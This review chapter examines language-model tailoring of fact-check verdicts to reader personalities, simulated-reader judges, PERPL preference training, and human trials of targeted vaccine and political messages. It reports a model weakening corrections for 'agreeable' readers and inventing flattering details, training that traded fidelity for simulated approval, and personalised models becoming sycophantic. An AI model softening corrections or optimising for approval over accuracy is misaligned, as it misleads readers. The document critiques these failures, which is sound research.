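Using readers' stated preferences could replace some of the guessing based on demographics. One example from Wen and colleagues concerned whether plants can absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit. A simulated woman with no education beyond secondary school, whose profile described a strong preference for careful deliberation, received a detailed explanation that included the limits of the evidence. A simulated man with a postgraduate degree, who preferred intuition, received only the verdict and a one-sentence reason. A system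 that assumed less educated readers want less detail would probably have given her the short text and him the detailed one.

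## Verdicts fitted to reader profiles and scored by simulated readers

Testing many kinds of tailoring on people is expensive. Rating five personality traits as high or low gives 32 types of reader, and a trial with 400 people of each type would need 12,800 participants. Simulated readers cost far less, so some teams now use language models both to write tailored verdicts and to score them. Two systems from 2026 work this way, with large reported gains over the original texts. Those gains matter only if simulated readers respond to verdicts roughly as people do, and other studies from the same year suggest that they often don't.

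### Thirty-two personalities

In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) tailored verdicts to reader profiles based on the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes people by their extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and openness to experience. Each trait is a matter of degree, but the team reduced it to a pair of opposites, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", which gave 2⁵ = 32 profiles.

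The team started with 933 verdicts on false claims from Full Fact, whose verdicts were also the starting point for VerMouth. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote each verdict for all 32 profiles, producing 29,856 texts. The team prompted it to act as a "communication strategist" and adjust tone, emotional appeal and emphasis "without altering the factual content". It also received Full Fact's article as a source of facts.

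Three models then acted as readers: Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which had written the texts. Each received the words "You are a character who is", followed by five trait words, and rated from 1 to 7 how persuasive a verdict was for someone with those traits. For each claim, a simulated reader rated four texts:

- The matched verdict, written for its own profile.
- A close mismatch, written for a profile that differed in one trait.
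- A distant mismatch, written for a profile that differed in two to five traits.
- Full Fact's generic verdict.

Unlike *MisinfoEval*, this design has the same reader rate matched, mismatched and generic texts on the same claim. But the question is about persuasiveness, not belief. The question also draws the judge's attention to the traits, which may raise the score of any text that visibly suits them.

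### Rewriting counted for more than fit

All three judges gave matched verdicts the highest average score and generic verdicts the lowest. Dell’Oglio and colleagues show the averages in a chart and report the differences as t-statistics of up to 92.93. A paired t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of comparisons even when the difference stays the same.

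A t-statistic grows with the number of comparisons, and dividing it by the square root of that number removes the influence. Counting one comparison for each claim and profile gives 29,856, which fits the published p-values and has a square root of about 173. Each result below is therefore an average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. These values are not on the same scale as the usual Cohen's d, but they show which gaps are large.

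| Comparison | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched minus mismatched | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mismatched minus generic | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Matched minus generic | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Most of the advantage over the generic verdict came from rewriting it, regardless of which personality the rewrite was for. With Llama3-8B as the judge, verdicts written for the wrong personality scored almost as well as those written for the right one. Even verdicts written for personalities far from the reader's beat the generic verdict, by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.21 for the three judges.

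Fit had a smaller but consistent effect. Scores were highest for matched texts, lower for close mismatches and lowest for distant ones. The effect was largest when Qwen3-32B was the judge. Dell’Oglio and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at picking out the text meant for them. However, Qwen3-32B also wrote the texts, and a model is likely to write and judge with the same idea of an extrovert, which real extroverts may not fit.

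The team also counted how often the matched verdict scored highest or tied for highest. It did so 70.59% of the time with Llama3-8B as the judge, 88.64% with Qwen3-8B and 68.78% with Qwen3-32B. Because ties count, a judge that gave every text a 6 would reach 100%, so Qwen3-8B's high figure may come from more ties rather than a better ability to tell the verdicts apart.

### Who wrote the generic verdicts

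Model judges tend to prefer model-written text. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it "does not confound" their evaluation, because a model wrote all the personalised verdicts. The argument holds when matched verdicts are compared with mismatched ones, but the large differences are in the comparisons with generic verdicts, where it fails because people at Full Fact wrote the generic verdicts.

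Human readers show no such preference on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments comparing model-written messages with human-written ones. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. People might therefore not share the judges' strong preference for the rewritten verdicts.

Length is another possible cause. Full Fact's verdict in the paper's main example has 30 words, and one of the tailored versions has 80. Qwen3-32B could easily produce a fairer baseline by rewriting each verdict persuasively for a general reader, at the same length as the tailored versions.

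### Thirty-two versions of a misquote

The paper's main example is a claim that Albert Bourla, the chief executive of the vaccine maker Pfizer, said he didn't need the Covid vaccine because he was healthy. Full Fact's generic verdict begins "This is a misquote from an interview from December." It adds that Bourla didn't want the vaccine ahead of more vulnerable people and has since had both doses. The verdict has no veracity label, so the word "misquote" is what indicates that the claim is inaccurate.

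None of the 32 tailored versions keeps that word. Twelve mention that Bourla's words were taken out of context, and three call the claim or clip "a partial representation" of the interview. The other 17 don't state that the claim misrepresents Bourla, although three offer "the full story" or "the full picture". Eight versions open with "Albert Bourla made his comments", which a reader could easily take to confirm that he said what the claim attributes to him. By contrast, Full Fact's *Pfizer CEO didn’t say he doesn’t need to be vaccinated* (2021), which checks another post making the same claim, opens its verdict with "False".

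The omissions vary with the reader profile. Ten of the 16 versions for "antagonistic" readers use the phrase "out of context" or a close variant, compared with only two of the 16 for "agreeable" readers. Qwen3-32B seems to have treated agreeable readers as people who would rather not be contradicted, so they received the weakest corrections. These versions all address a single claim, and the pattern may not hold across the other 932.

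Some versions also add details and praise. Full Fact's *Chris Preddie wrong about Pfizer CEO not taking Covid vaccine*, the article that Qwen3-32B had as its source, supports some of these additions but not others.

| Addition | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| Bourla had both doses "by March" | Correct. He posted a photo of his second dose on 10 March. |
| The interview was with CNBC | Correct. |
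| He made "a principled choice" to wait | Doubtful. People like him were not yet eligible, and he was looking for a way to get vaccinated before his turn. |
| He has shown "full confidence in the vaccine" | Partial. He wanted to demonstrate the company's confidence, but "full" is an addition. |
| He "continues to support the importance of vaccination" | None. |

The "principled choice" is the most misleading addition. In the interview, Bourla said he would be vaccinated as soon as he could, but did not want to set an example of "cutting the line". He then mentioned polling which suggested that seeing a vaccine maker's chief executive vaccinated would encourage other people, and said he was trying to arrange his own vaccination for that reason. Praising him for waiting presents a public relations problem as a sacrifice, and could put off readers who already distrust Pfizer.

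All 32 versions leave out the most useful fact in the article, that Bourla did mention his health. He said he was 59, in good health and not working on the front line, so vaccination was not yet recommended for his "type". Viewers who heard this in the clip may reject a verdict that ignores it. Full Fact's short verdict also leaves it out, but a rewrite for a doubtful viewer could have explained that Bourla gave his health as a reason for waiting, not for refusing. The personality profiles did not cover why a reader believed the claim, so the model had no basis for choosing this evidence.

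The judges saw only the claim and the verdict, so they could not have penalised the unsupported additions. The team did not measure fidelity separately. Dell'Oglio and colleagues call for tests with human participants, and other researchers have since tested personality-targeted vaccine corrections on people.

### Learning from simulated preferences

A simulated reader may choose a text because it is better written, not because it suits the reader's profile. A model that learns from such choices will learn to write well rather than to tailor. Wen and colleagues designed PERPL, a system that rewrites an existing explanation for a reader profile, to separate writing quality from fit to the profile. Each profile includes demographics, news habits, and ratings of the reader's preference for deliberation, preference for intuition and willingness to consider opposing evidence. The team made ten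 profiles for each of 2,080 claims by drawing these attributes at random.

GPT-5.6-Sol first writes four explanations of each claim from the same evidence and veracity label:

- A direct one gives the label and the shortest sufficient support.
- An evidence-led one sets out what each piece of evidence shows.
- A reasoning-led one explains how the findings lead to the conclusion.
- A plain-language one uses familiar words.

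A cheaper model, GPT-5.6-Luna, checks the four texts for fidelity and style. A claim stays in the dataset only if all four pass within two rounds of revision.

Qwen3.8-27B then plays a reader with a given profile and picks the text that best suits that profile. Models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so the model chooses four times, with every text appearing once in each position. A text counts as preferred only if it is picked at least three times. It must then also be picked over the original explanation, whichever of the two is listed first.

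These precautions made the choices more stable, but many still depended on the order. In a test on 30 claims with three profiles each, only 58.9% of choices made from a single order stayed the same under another order, compared with 71.0% under the three-out-of-four rule. Requiring four out of four raised the figure to 82.1%, but left a usable choice in only 31.1% of cases.

The most distinctive part of the method is the reciprocal pair. For example, a deliberative reader may prefer the reasoning-led text about a claim, while an intuitive reader prefers the direct one. The system asks each reader to compare those two texts, again in both orders, and keeps the pair only if each still prefers their original choice. If both preferred the same text, its general quality could explain the result, and the pair would provide no evidence about tailoring.

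### The preference loss

These choices become training data for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model first learns to imitate the preferred texts, then learns from the reciprocal pairs. Training relies on a score for each text y, given an input x that contains the claim, evidence, label, original explanation and reader profile:

s(y) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token t | x and the earlier tokens)

Tokens are words or parts of words, and n is their number. The score is the average log-probability per token, so a long text doesn't score lower just for being long. For each pair, training then reduces this loss:

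Loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Δ(y) is the model's current score for a text minus the score from a frozen copy the team made before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two texts' Δ values. At the start, both Δ values are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the preferred text's score by 0.2 and lowers the rejected text's by 0.3, the loss falls to 0.47 with β = 1.

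In a reciprocal pair, the preferred and rejected texts swap when the reader profile changes. Making one text more likely for both readers would reduce the loss for one and increase it for the other, so the model can reduce both losses only by using the profile.

The loss depends on the gap between the two texts' scores, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write either text. For example, it would also fall to 0.47 if the preferred text's score dropped by 0.1 and the rejected text's by 0.6. The team therefore adds a term that rewards a high score for the preferred text.

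### Ranking new versions

The best explanation for a reader may not be in any of the four fixed styles. In the last stage, the model writes four new versions for each claim and profile, and the auditor removes any that fail on fidelity. The simulated reader compares every pair among the rest, along with the model's default version, in both orders. Each version then receives a Borda score, named after a method of counting votes:

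b(y) = (1/(m − 1)) × Σ (a₁ + a₂)/2

The sum runs over the other m − 1 versions, and a₁ and a₂ are the results in the two orders, each +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If there are five versions and one of them beats two others in both orders, wins once and loses once against a third, and loses twice to the fourth, its score is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25.

Up to two versions with positive scores become preferred texts if each clearly beats at least one other version and neither clearly beats the other. The versions they clearly beat become the rejected texts, and the model trains on these new pairs with a similar loss function.

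### What PERPL gained

Wen and colleagues tested PERPL on 271 new claims, with ten reader profiles for each claim. The three models that checked the rewrites for fidelity also simulated the readers. A rewrite succeeded if it passed the fidelity check and the simulated reader preferred it to the original explanation, whichever was shown first.

| Writer | Fidelity | Success, Qwen judge | Success, GPT judge | Success, GLM judge |
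|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 74.0 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1 | 77.8 | 96.4 | 81.2 |
| PERPL | 95.8 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 81.5 |

Training improved the small model greatly, and its average success rate of 86.2% was slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 85.1%. That lead depends on the Qwen judge, the same model that supplied the training preferences. Averaged over the GPT and GLM judges alone, Astra leads by 88.8% to 86.3%, though it may have had an advantage with the GPT judge, which comes from the same company. When the judges compared the two systems' rewrites directly, all three chose PERPL's more often. The GPT judge did so by only 37.4% to 30.5% and had no consistent preference in the remaining cases.

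PERPL also did better when it wrote for the right profile. Averaged over the three judges, the matched text won 49.4% of comparisons with rewrites for a randomly chosen other profile and lost 16.5%. Against rewrites for the most dissimilar profile, it won 62.4% and lost 12.2%. Since the same model wrote both texts, a preference for model-written prose can't explain this result. It is much better evidence of fit than the gap between personality-tailored verdicts and Full Fact's originals.

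However, the study didn't include a generic rewrite for comparison. Every competing model received the reader profile, so the results don't show whether ten tailored explanations would please readers more than one good rewrite for everybody. The tailored explanations also may not have differed much from one another. On a measure of difference in meaning, where 0 means identical, the typical distance between two readers' explanations was 0.083, up from 0.068 before the final stage.

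The simulated readers also did not stop PERPL from using odd wording. In the detailed explanations from the carbon dioxide example, the model repeatedly mentions "the supplied evidence" and "the supplied material". These phrases refer to documents in its prompt, which the public would not have seen. Human testers would probably have complained about the wording at once.

### Preference against fidelity

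Tests of PERPL with parts removed show how training for preference can damage fidelity. In these tests, only GPT-5.6-Luna checked fidelity and only the Qwen judge chose between texts, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Training | Fidelity | Preferred to the original | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the final stage | 95.4 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| Final stage, one preferred text per case | 88.3 | 91.4 | 80.8 |
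| Final stage, no Borda ranking | 87.8 | 90.4 | 79.0 |
| Complete system | 93.3 | 89.8 | 83.8 |

The version that learned from a single favourite beat the original explanation more often than any other version did, but it failed the fidelity check nearly twice as often as the complete system. Every training text had passed an audit, so occasional errors in those texts are unlikely to fully account for the higher failure rate. The model probably learned features that readers liked, such as a firmer conclusion, and exaggerated them on new claims. A developer who monitored only reader preference would have chosen this less accurate version.

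Reciprocal pairs raised the combined score modestly, from 77.3% with imitation alone to 78.9%. Ordinary preference training, with the original explanation as the rejected text, lowered it to 74.5%.

MURSE, a Chinese system presented in *Tailoring Rumor Debunking to You* (Pang and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated readers at a different point. According to Wen and colleagues, it has a model revise each rumour-debunking passage repeatedly in response to feedback from simulated users. This needs no special training and could adapt to a new kind of reader immediately, but each passage takes several rounds of writing and feedback and depends directly on the simulated users' judgement.

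### How closely simulated readers resemble people

A simulated reader could be useful if it ranked texts in roughly the order people would, even if it couldn't predict their exact beliefs. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 391 people in Britain. Participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then repeated the task for every participant, using a profile with that person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

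The models' rankings had almost no relation to the people's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, average agreement ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. With about 1,170 rankings of three comments each, random ordering would usually give an average within 0.04 of zero. Qwen3-32B, the writer and one of the judges in the personality study, scored −0.02. People also disagreed with one another about the comments, so no model could have matched them all. But the models ranked mostly the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating, which is a serious fault in a tool for testing tailored text.

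Pohl and colleagues also found no notable effect of personality on how far people's views moved, but agreeableness predicted the change in the simulations by Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.6. Dell'Oglio and colleagues report that openness tended to make their simulated readers easier to persuade and neuroticism could make them harder to persuade. These results may reflect what models associate with the words "open" and "neurotic" rather than how people with those traits respond to a fact-check.

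Knowing a person's initial view helped the models far more than knowing their personality. Given that view, five of the six models did not significantly overestimate or underestimate people's final views on average, although they still made sizeable errors about individuals. All six failed when they had to guess the initial view from the profile. Removing personality and demographics from the prompt did not consistently make the simulations worse. The profiles in both tailoring studies leave out whether the reader believed the claim, which is probably the most important fact about someone about to read a correction.

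Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found no sign that simulations work better for factual beliefs than for opinions like those on football or basic income. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. For 3,016 pairs of replies, one acknowledged and one not, eight models judged whether each reply would change the poster's view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with posters no more often on factual claims than on questions of value or policy. Some posters may have changed their minds without saying so, which would lower even a perfect judge's score, but probably not to this level.

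The models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people. Consistent results from three model judges, as in both tailoring studies, are therefore much less reassuring than they would be from three groups of human readers. Chen and colleagues also found that replies with new content persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. A system that learns from simulated readers could learn to repeat a reader's own words when an unfamiliar fact would be more persuasive.

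Profiles also influence simulated people too much. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys in the United States and South Korea, and asked how far each person would believe or share certain false claims. The simulated answers correlated modestly with the real ones. But the profiles explained only 4% to 23% of the variation in the human answers, and far more of the variation in the simulated ones. The models relied heavily on attitudes, such as trust in science, and largely ignored who each participant discussed the news with.

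This exaggeration would make tailoring look more effective than it is. If a profile largely determines how a simulated reader responds, a text fitted to it will produce a large gain. Real readers with the same profile differ much more, so the same text would suit fewer of them.

*BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict whether particular Americans would judge a claim true. Adding only a demographic trait to the prompt made predictions less accurate than giving no profile. Adding typical survey answers from the person's demographic group, on matters such as morals or trust in institutions, raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% in one dataset and from 88.9% to 90.9% in another. These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from whichever type of belief worked best in each test.

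Borah and colleagues also swapped the demographic trait in the prompt, for example from female to male, for claims that real people in both groups had judged alike. A change in the model's prediction after the swap is a sign of stereotyping. Llama and DeepSeek models changed their predictions much more often than Mistral and Qwen models, so the choice of judge can determine how much a demographic label appears to matter.

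Researchers often validate simulations in ways that would miss all these problems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies that test whether people can tell simulated answers from real ones, or whether the results look plausible to an expert. A simulated reader could pass both tests and still rank verdicts in the wrong order. It would be more useful to have a few hundred people who believe a claim rate the same verdicts, and to compare their ratings with those of the simulated readers before anyone trains a system on the simulated scores.

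### When the writer knows the reader

A reader profile can also affect the model that writes the verdict. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, and personal details could make this easier. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had nine models answer the same prompts with and without a description of an invented user's demographics, personality and intelligence. Another model compared each pair of answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

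When people asked for advice, answers personalised with details about the user were more emotionally validating than unpersonalised ones in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%. But they accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8%, so the models challenged users more often when given personal details. In a set of moral disputes where the user was at fault, personalisation again made the answers more comforting and hedged but did not change how the models assigned blame.

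In debates, the models gave way more easily when their replies were personalised. After a user agreed or disagreed with them, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. In a test with one model, demographic details alone had this effect, but neutral, irrelevant text did not. In ten-round debates, the same model did not abandon its position significantly more often when given a profile of its opponent, unless the opponent also argued from invented personal experience.

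Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation did not systematically increase how often answers to factual questions changed to suit the user. A profile is therefore unlikely to change a verdict from "false" to "true". Extra hedging is the more realistic danger, since "there is no evidence for this" can become "this may not be the full picture" without any fact changing. The Bourla verdicts for agreeable readers softened in a similar way, although the model had been prompted to change the tone.

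A publisher could reduce this risk by having one model write the label and its supporting sentence without seeing a reader profile, and letting the tailoring model change only the text around them. Every reader of the verdict on the Bourla claim would then learn that the quotation was wrong, whatever the tone of the rest.

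## Vaccine corrections aimed at personality and at pseudoscientific belief

Dell'Oglio and colleagues' simulated readers gave their highest scores to verdicts written for their own personality. In *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, Lu (2025) tested a similar idea on people. The study compared a good generic correction about vaccines with two AI-written ones, one aimed at extraverts and the other at people with pseudoscientific beliefs. The correction for extraverts reduced false beliefs about as much as the generic one. The correction for believers in pseudoscience did not work, and it hardened the attitudes of some of the people it was meant for.

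### Lu's four groups

Lu randomly assigned 1,435 American adults to four groups. One group read a text unrelated to vaccines, and another read a generic correction taken from real-world material. The other two groups each read one of the AI-written corrections. Participants rated their agreement with false statements about vaccines before and after reading.

This design avoids the main faults of *MisinfoEval* and the simulated-reader studies. Lu measured people's beliefs, included a group that received no correction, and compared the targeted messages with a high-quality generic one.

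Everyone in the extraversion group read the same text, written for extraverts, so it was mismatched for introverts. The text worked particularly well among more extraverted readers. This could be because it matched their personality, or because extraverts respond more to corrections of any kind. To attribute the result to the match, a researcher has to find a wider gap between extraverts and introverts with the targeted text than with the generic one.

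False beliefs dropped, but general attitudes to vaccination did not improve. Someone can accept that vaccines don't cause autism and still dislike the idea of getting one. That matters less to a fact-checker, whose job is to correct the claim, than to a health department that wants more people vaccinated.

### How large a difference Lu could have missed

Each group in Lu had about 359 people. By the 16/d² rule, that gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations between two groups, before adjusting for prior belief. If beliefs before and after reading correlated at 0.7, this adjustment would lower the threshold to about 0.15. Lu could therefore easily have missed a small gain from targeting, such as 0.05 standard deviations.

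Testing whether the targeted text suited extraverts better than introverts is even harder, because splitting the two groups by extraversion gives four averages, each from half as many people. The standard error of the comparison doubles, from √(2/n) to √(8/n), and the smallest difference Lu could reliably detect rises to about 0.42, or 0.30 after the same adjustment. Using each person's exact extraversion score instead of two categories would help somewhat.

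### Who wrote the messages

An AI model wrote both targeted corrections, but the generic one came from real-world material. If the model is the better writer, its skill may have hidden a harmful effect of targeting, and if it is the worse writer, targeting may have made up for the weaker writing.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found little average difference in persuasiveness between texts written by language models and texts written by people, but authorship can still matter for a particular pair of texts. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) asked people to compare vaccination messages with versions that ChatGPT had reworked. Participants rated the ChatGPT versions slightly higher overall, and generally scored them higher when they were longer.

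This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two targeted texts. AI wrote both, and only the one for extraverts worked, so AI authorship alone can't explain why the other one failed.

### Why a believer's own terms might backfire

Lu told Finnegan (2025), in *Vaccine information*, that when a message feels personally relevant, "people may be more open to changing misbeliefs". That is easier to achieve for extraverts than for people with pseudoscientific beliefs, because a writer can adopt a sociable tone without endorsing anything false. Fitting a text to a pseudoscientific worldview may involve agreeing with part of it.

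Here is an invented example:

"Vaccines are the natural choice, because they let your body build its own defences."

A reader may believe that natural things are safer and that vaccines are unnatural. If a correction endorses the first belief but fails to change the second, it only strengthens the reader's reason for avoiding vaccines. Their attitude to vaccination could then worsen without any change in their agreement with a particular false statement. This would fit Lu's result, since the backfire was in attitudes, but it is only one possible explanation.

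A preference for natural things is associated with lower vaccination. In *I trust my immunity more than your vaccines*, a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic, the correlation was −0.38 among 937 people. The use of pseudoscientific practices had almost no correlation with vaccination (−0.02). "Pseudoscientific belief" therefore covers some things that correlate with vaccination and others that don't, so a message aimed at all of them could easily address the wrong one.

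Repeating a believer's ideas can also make them more familiar or more vivid. Genetic Literacy Project's *Using scare tactics to challenge bogus cures makes people trust false remedies* (2026) describes research in which corrections that mentioned both a frightening disease and its fake cure strengthened belief in the cure. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an experiment from 2017, people who read a "myths vs. facts" correction ended up believing more strongly in a link between vaccines and autism than an uncorrected group did. However, that experiment had only about 30 people per group, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

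Lu's backfire result needs similar caution because it concerns a subgroup. If strong believers made up a quarter of the sample, each group had about 90 of them, and Lu could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations. Statistically significant estimates from groups this small tend to be too large. Backfire is also rare in the wider research on fact-checks, so another team should repeat the test with strong believers before anyone treats the result as settled.

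Lu concludes that people need to oversee and refine AI-written corrections. An expert reviewer would catch false statements, but an accurate message can still backfire. Testing each message on a few hundred people who hold pseudoscientific beliefs would be a better safeguard.

### Vaccine messages and the reader's conscientiousness

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three experiments with 618 people on how personality matching works. The experiments tested attempts to persuade people to do or buy something, not to correct false claims.

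In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages promoting either flu vaccination or smartwatches. For each topic, one pair had a version for conscientious people and a version for careless people, and another pair had versions for people high and low in openness. Participants read both versions and marked on an 11-point scale which was more persuasive, which improved their attitude more and which made them more likely to act.

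Personality predicted these preferences in only one of the four combinations. Conscientious people preferred the conscientious vaccine message more strongly than less conscientious people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. The researchers think GPT-4 changed the arguments as well as the style. For example, its smartwatch message for open-minded people described "a timepiece of art" and said little about what the watch does.

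In the second experiment, they told GPT-4 which features both versions had to cover. Personality then predicted preferences in nearly all the comparisons, with significant differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the third experiment, which used five new topics, personality predicted preferences in 16 of 18 comparisons. Keeping the content the same seems to help, and it should also help in a fact-check, where every reader needs the same essential evidence. But the effect of conscientiousness on the vaccine messages was smaller than in the first experiment, so part of the earlier effect may have come from the different arguments or from chance.

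Participants also shared ideas about how a message on each topic should sound, which Xu, Zhou and Zhao call topic stereotypes. Vaccination seems responsible, so people generally preferred the conscientious message, which called it "a responsible, scientifically grounded way to prevent flu". The careless version described it as "a quick shot" that would avoid trouble.

For a publisher choosing a text, this shared preference matters more than matching the text to the reader's personality. In the second experiment, the average preference for the conscientious vaccine message was about 0.48 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint. More and less conscientious readers differed by at most 0.45 standard deviations, which puts their averages at roughly 0.7 and 0.26. Even the less conscientious readers leaned towards the conscientious message, so the publisher should show it to everyone.

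The experiments had no generic message, and almost all the participants had degrees. Reading two versions side by side also makes their differences more obvious than they would be to someone who sees only one.

Preferences like these may not predict what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect people's decisions to donate.

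### Political messages fitted to the reader

Larger trials have measured changes in political opinion rather than belief in false claims. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used all four arms needed to test tailoring. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read either a GPT-4 argument of about 200 words on one of four issues or no argument.

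GPT-4 received one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, for the matched arguments and wrong facts for the mismatched ones. The table shows how many percentage points each argument added to support for the position it defended, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
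| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

In the last row, only the difference between generic and mismatched arguments is statistically significant. Matched arguments did 1.4 points worse than generic ones. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely here.

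On NATO, matched arguments beat mismatched ones by nearly five points, but the generic argument did better than either.

Each additional fact about the reader added 0.13 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes.

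The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that tailoring to simple demographic facts was never likely to work, and that researchers should use richer psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that other methods may succeed. But they point out that real campaigns have demographic data, and that several of the studies cited against them did not directly measure attitude change in a randomised experiment.

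One of those studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), found that AI-written political adverts were more persuasive when they matched the reader's openness than when they didn't, according to Xu, Zhou and Zhao. Because it compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, it can't show that matched adverts are more persuasive than a good generic one. Lu's trial did compare a text aimed at a psychological trait with a generic text, and the two had roughly the same effect on beliefs.

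The most precise estimate of the effect of tailoring comes from conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). In one version, the model received the person's opinion and their explanation of it, which is the deeper kind of tailoring. The advantage may be small partly because people reveal their reasons during a conversation, so even a chatbot without a profile can respond to them.

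Facts changed opinions more than personalisation did. Models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to provide information moved them by 10.60. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two more facts. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, is the nearest equivalent in these trials to a correction aimed at a worldview, and it did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

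Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a fact-checker can't simply ask the model for more facts.

### The cost of a message meant for someone else

A study of donations gives a clearer idea of the harm from getting a reader's profile wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, ran two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short appeals for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and others by people. The appeals were generic, matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or written for someone with a different profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see one written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants rated each appeal and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

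These are the average persuasiveness ratings from the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Writer | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| People | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

GPT-4.5's matched appeals did no better than its generic ones, but its mismatched appeals scored about 0.4 points lower. The first experiment had the same pattern. The differences among human-written appeals were small and not statistically significant. GPT-4.5 may have made its intended audience more obvious, so that other readers felt left out.

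Donations followed a less consistent pattern. Mismatched appeals reduced donations in the first experiment, but in the second, participants gave 11.0% of their bonus after mismatched appeals, almost the same as the 11.1% they gave after generic ones. They gave 13.7% after matched appeals, significantly more than after either of the others. The gain from matched over generic appeals was about a quarter of a cent, and participants were donating money the researchers had given them.

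Caffier and colleagues attribute this gain to the writers in the second experiment, who wrote for people like themselves. That can explain at most part of the gain, because the average also includes GPT-4.5's appeals, which the team reused from the first experiment.

A publisher can weigh the benefit of a right guess against the cost of a wrong one. If a matched text gains g points over the generic text, a mismatched text loses c points, and the system guesses correctly for a share p of readers, the average gain is:

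Average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × c

Tailoring improves the average result only if p, the share of readers the system profiles correctly, is greater than c/(g + c), where g is the gain from a match and c is the loss from a mismatch. If a match gains 1 point and a mismatch loses 3, the system has to be right about more than 75% of readers. Matching did not make GPT-4.5's appeals more persuasive, so tailoring would not have helped on that measure at any level of accuracy. The donation experiments may overstate c because they deliberately used mismatched profiles that were very different from the reader's, while a real system would more often get one or two facts wrong.

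In Lu's trial, the correction written for strong believers in pseudoscience backfired among those same readers. More accurate profiling would not have prevented this, because a system with perfect profiles would still have sent them that correction.

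## Fact-checking chatbots with a left or right slant

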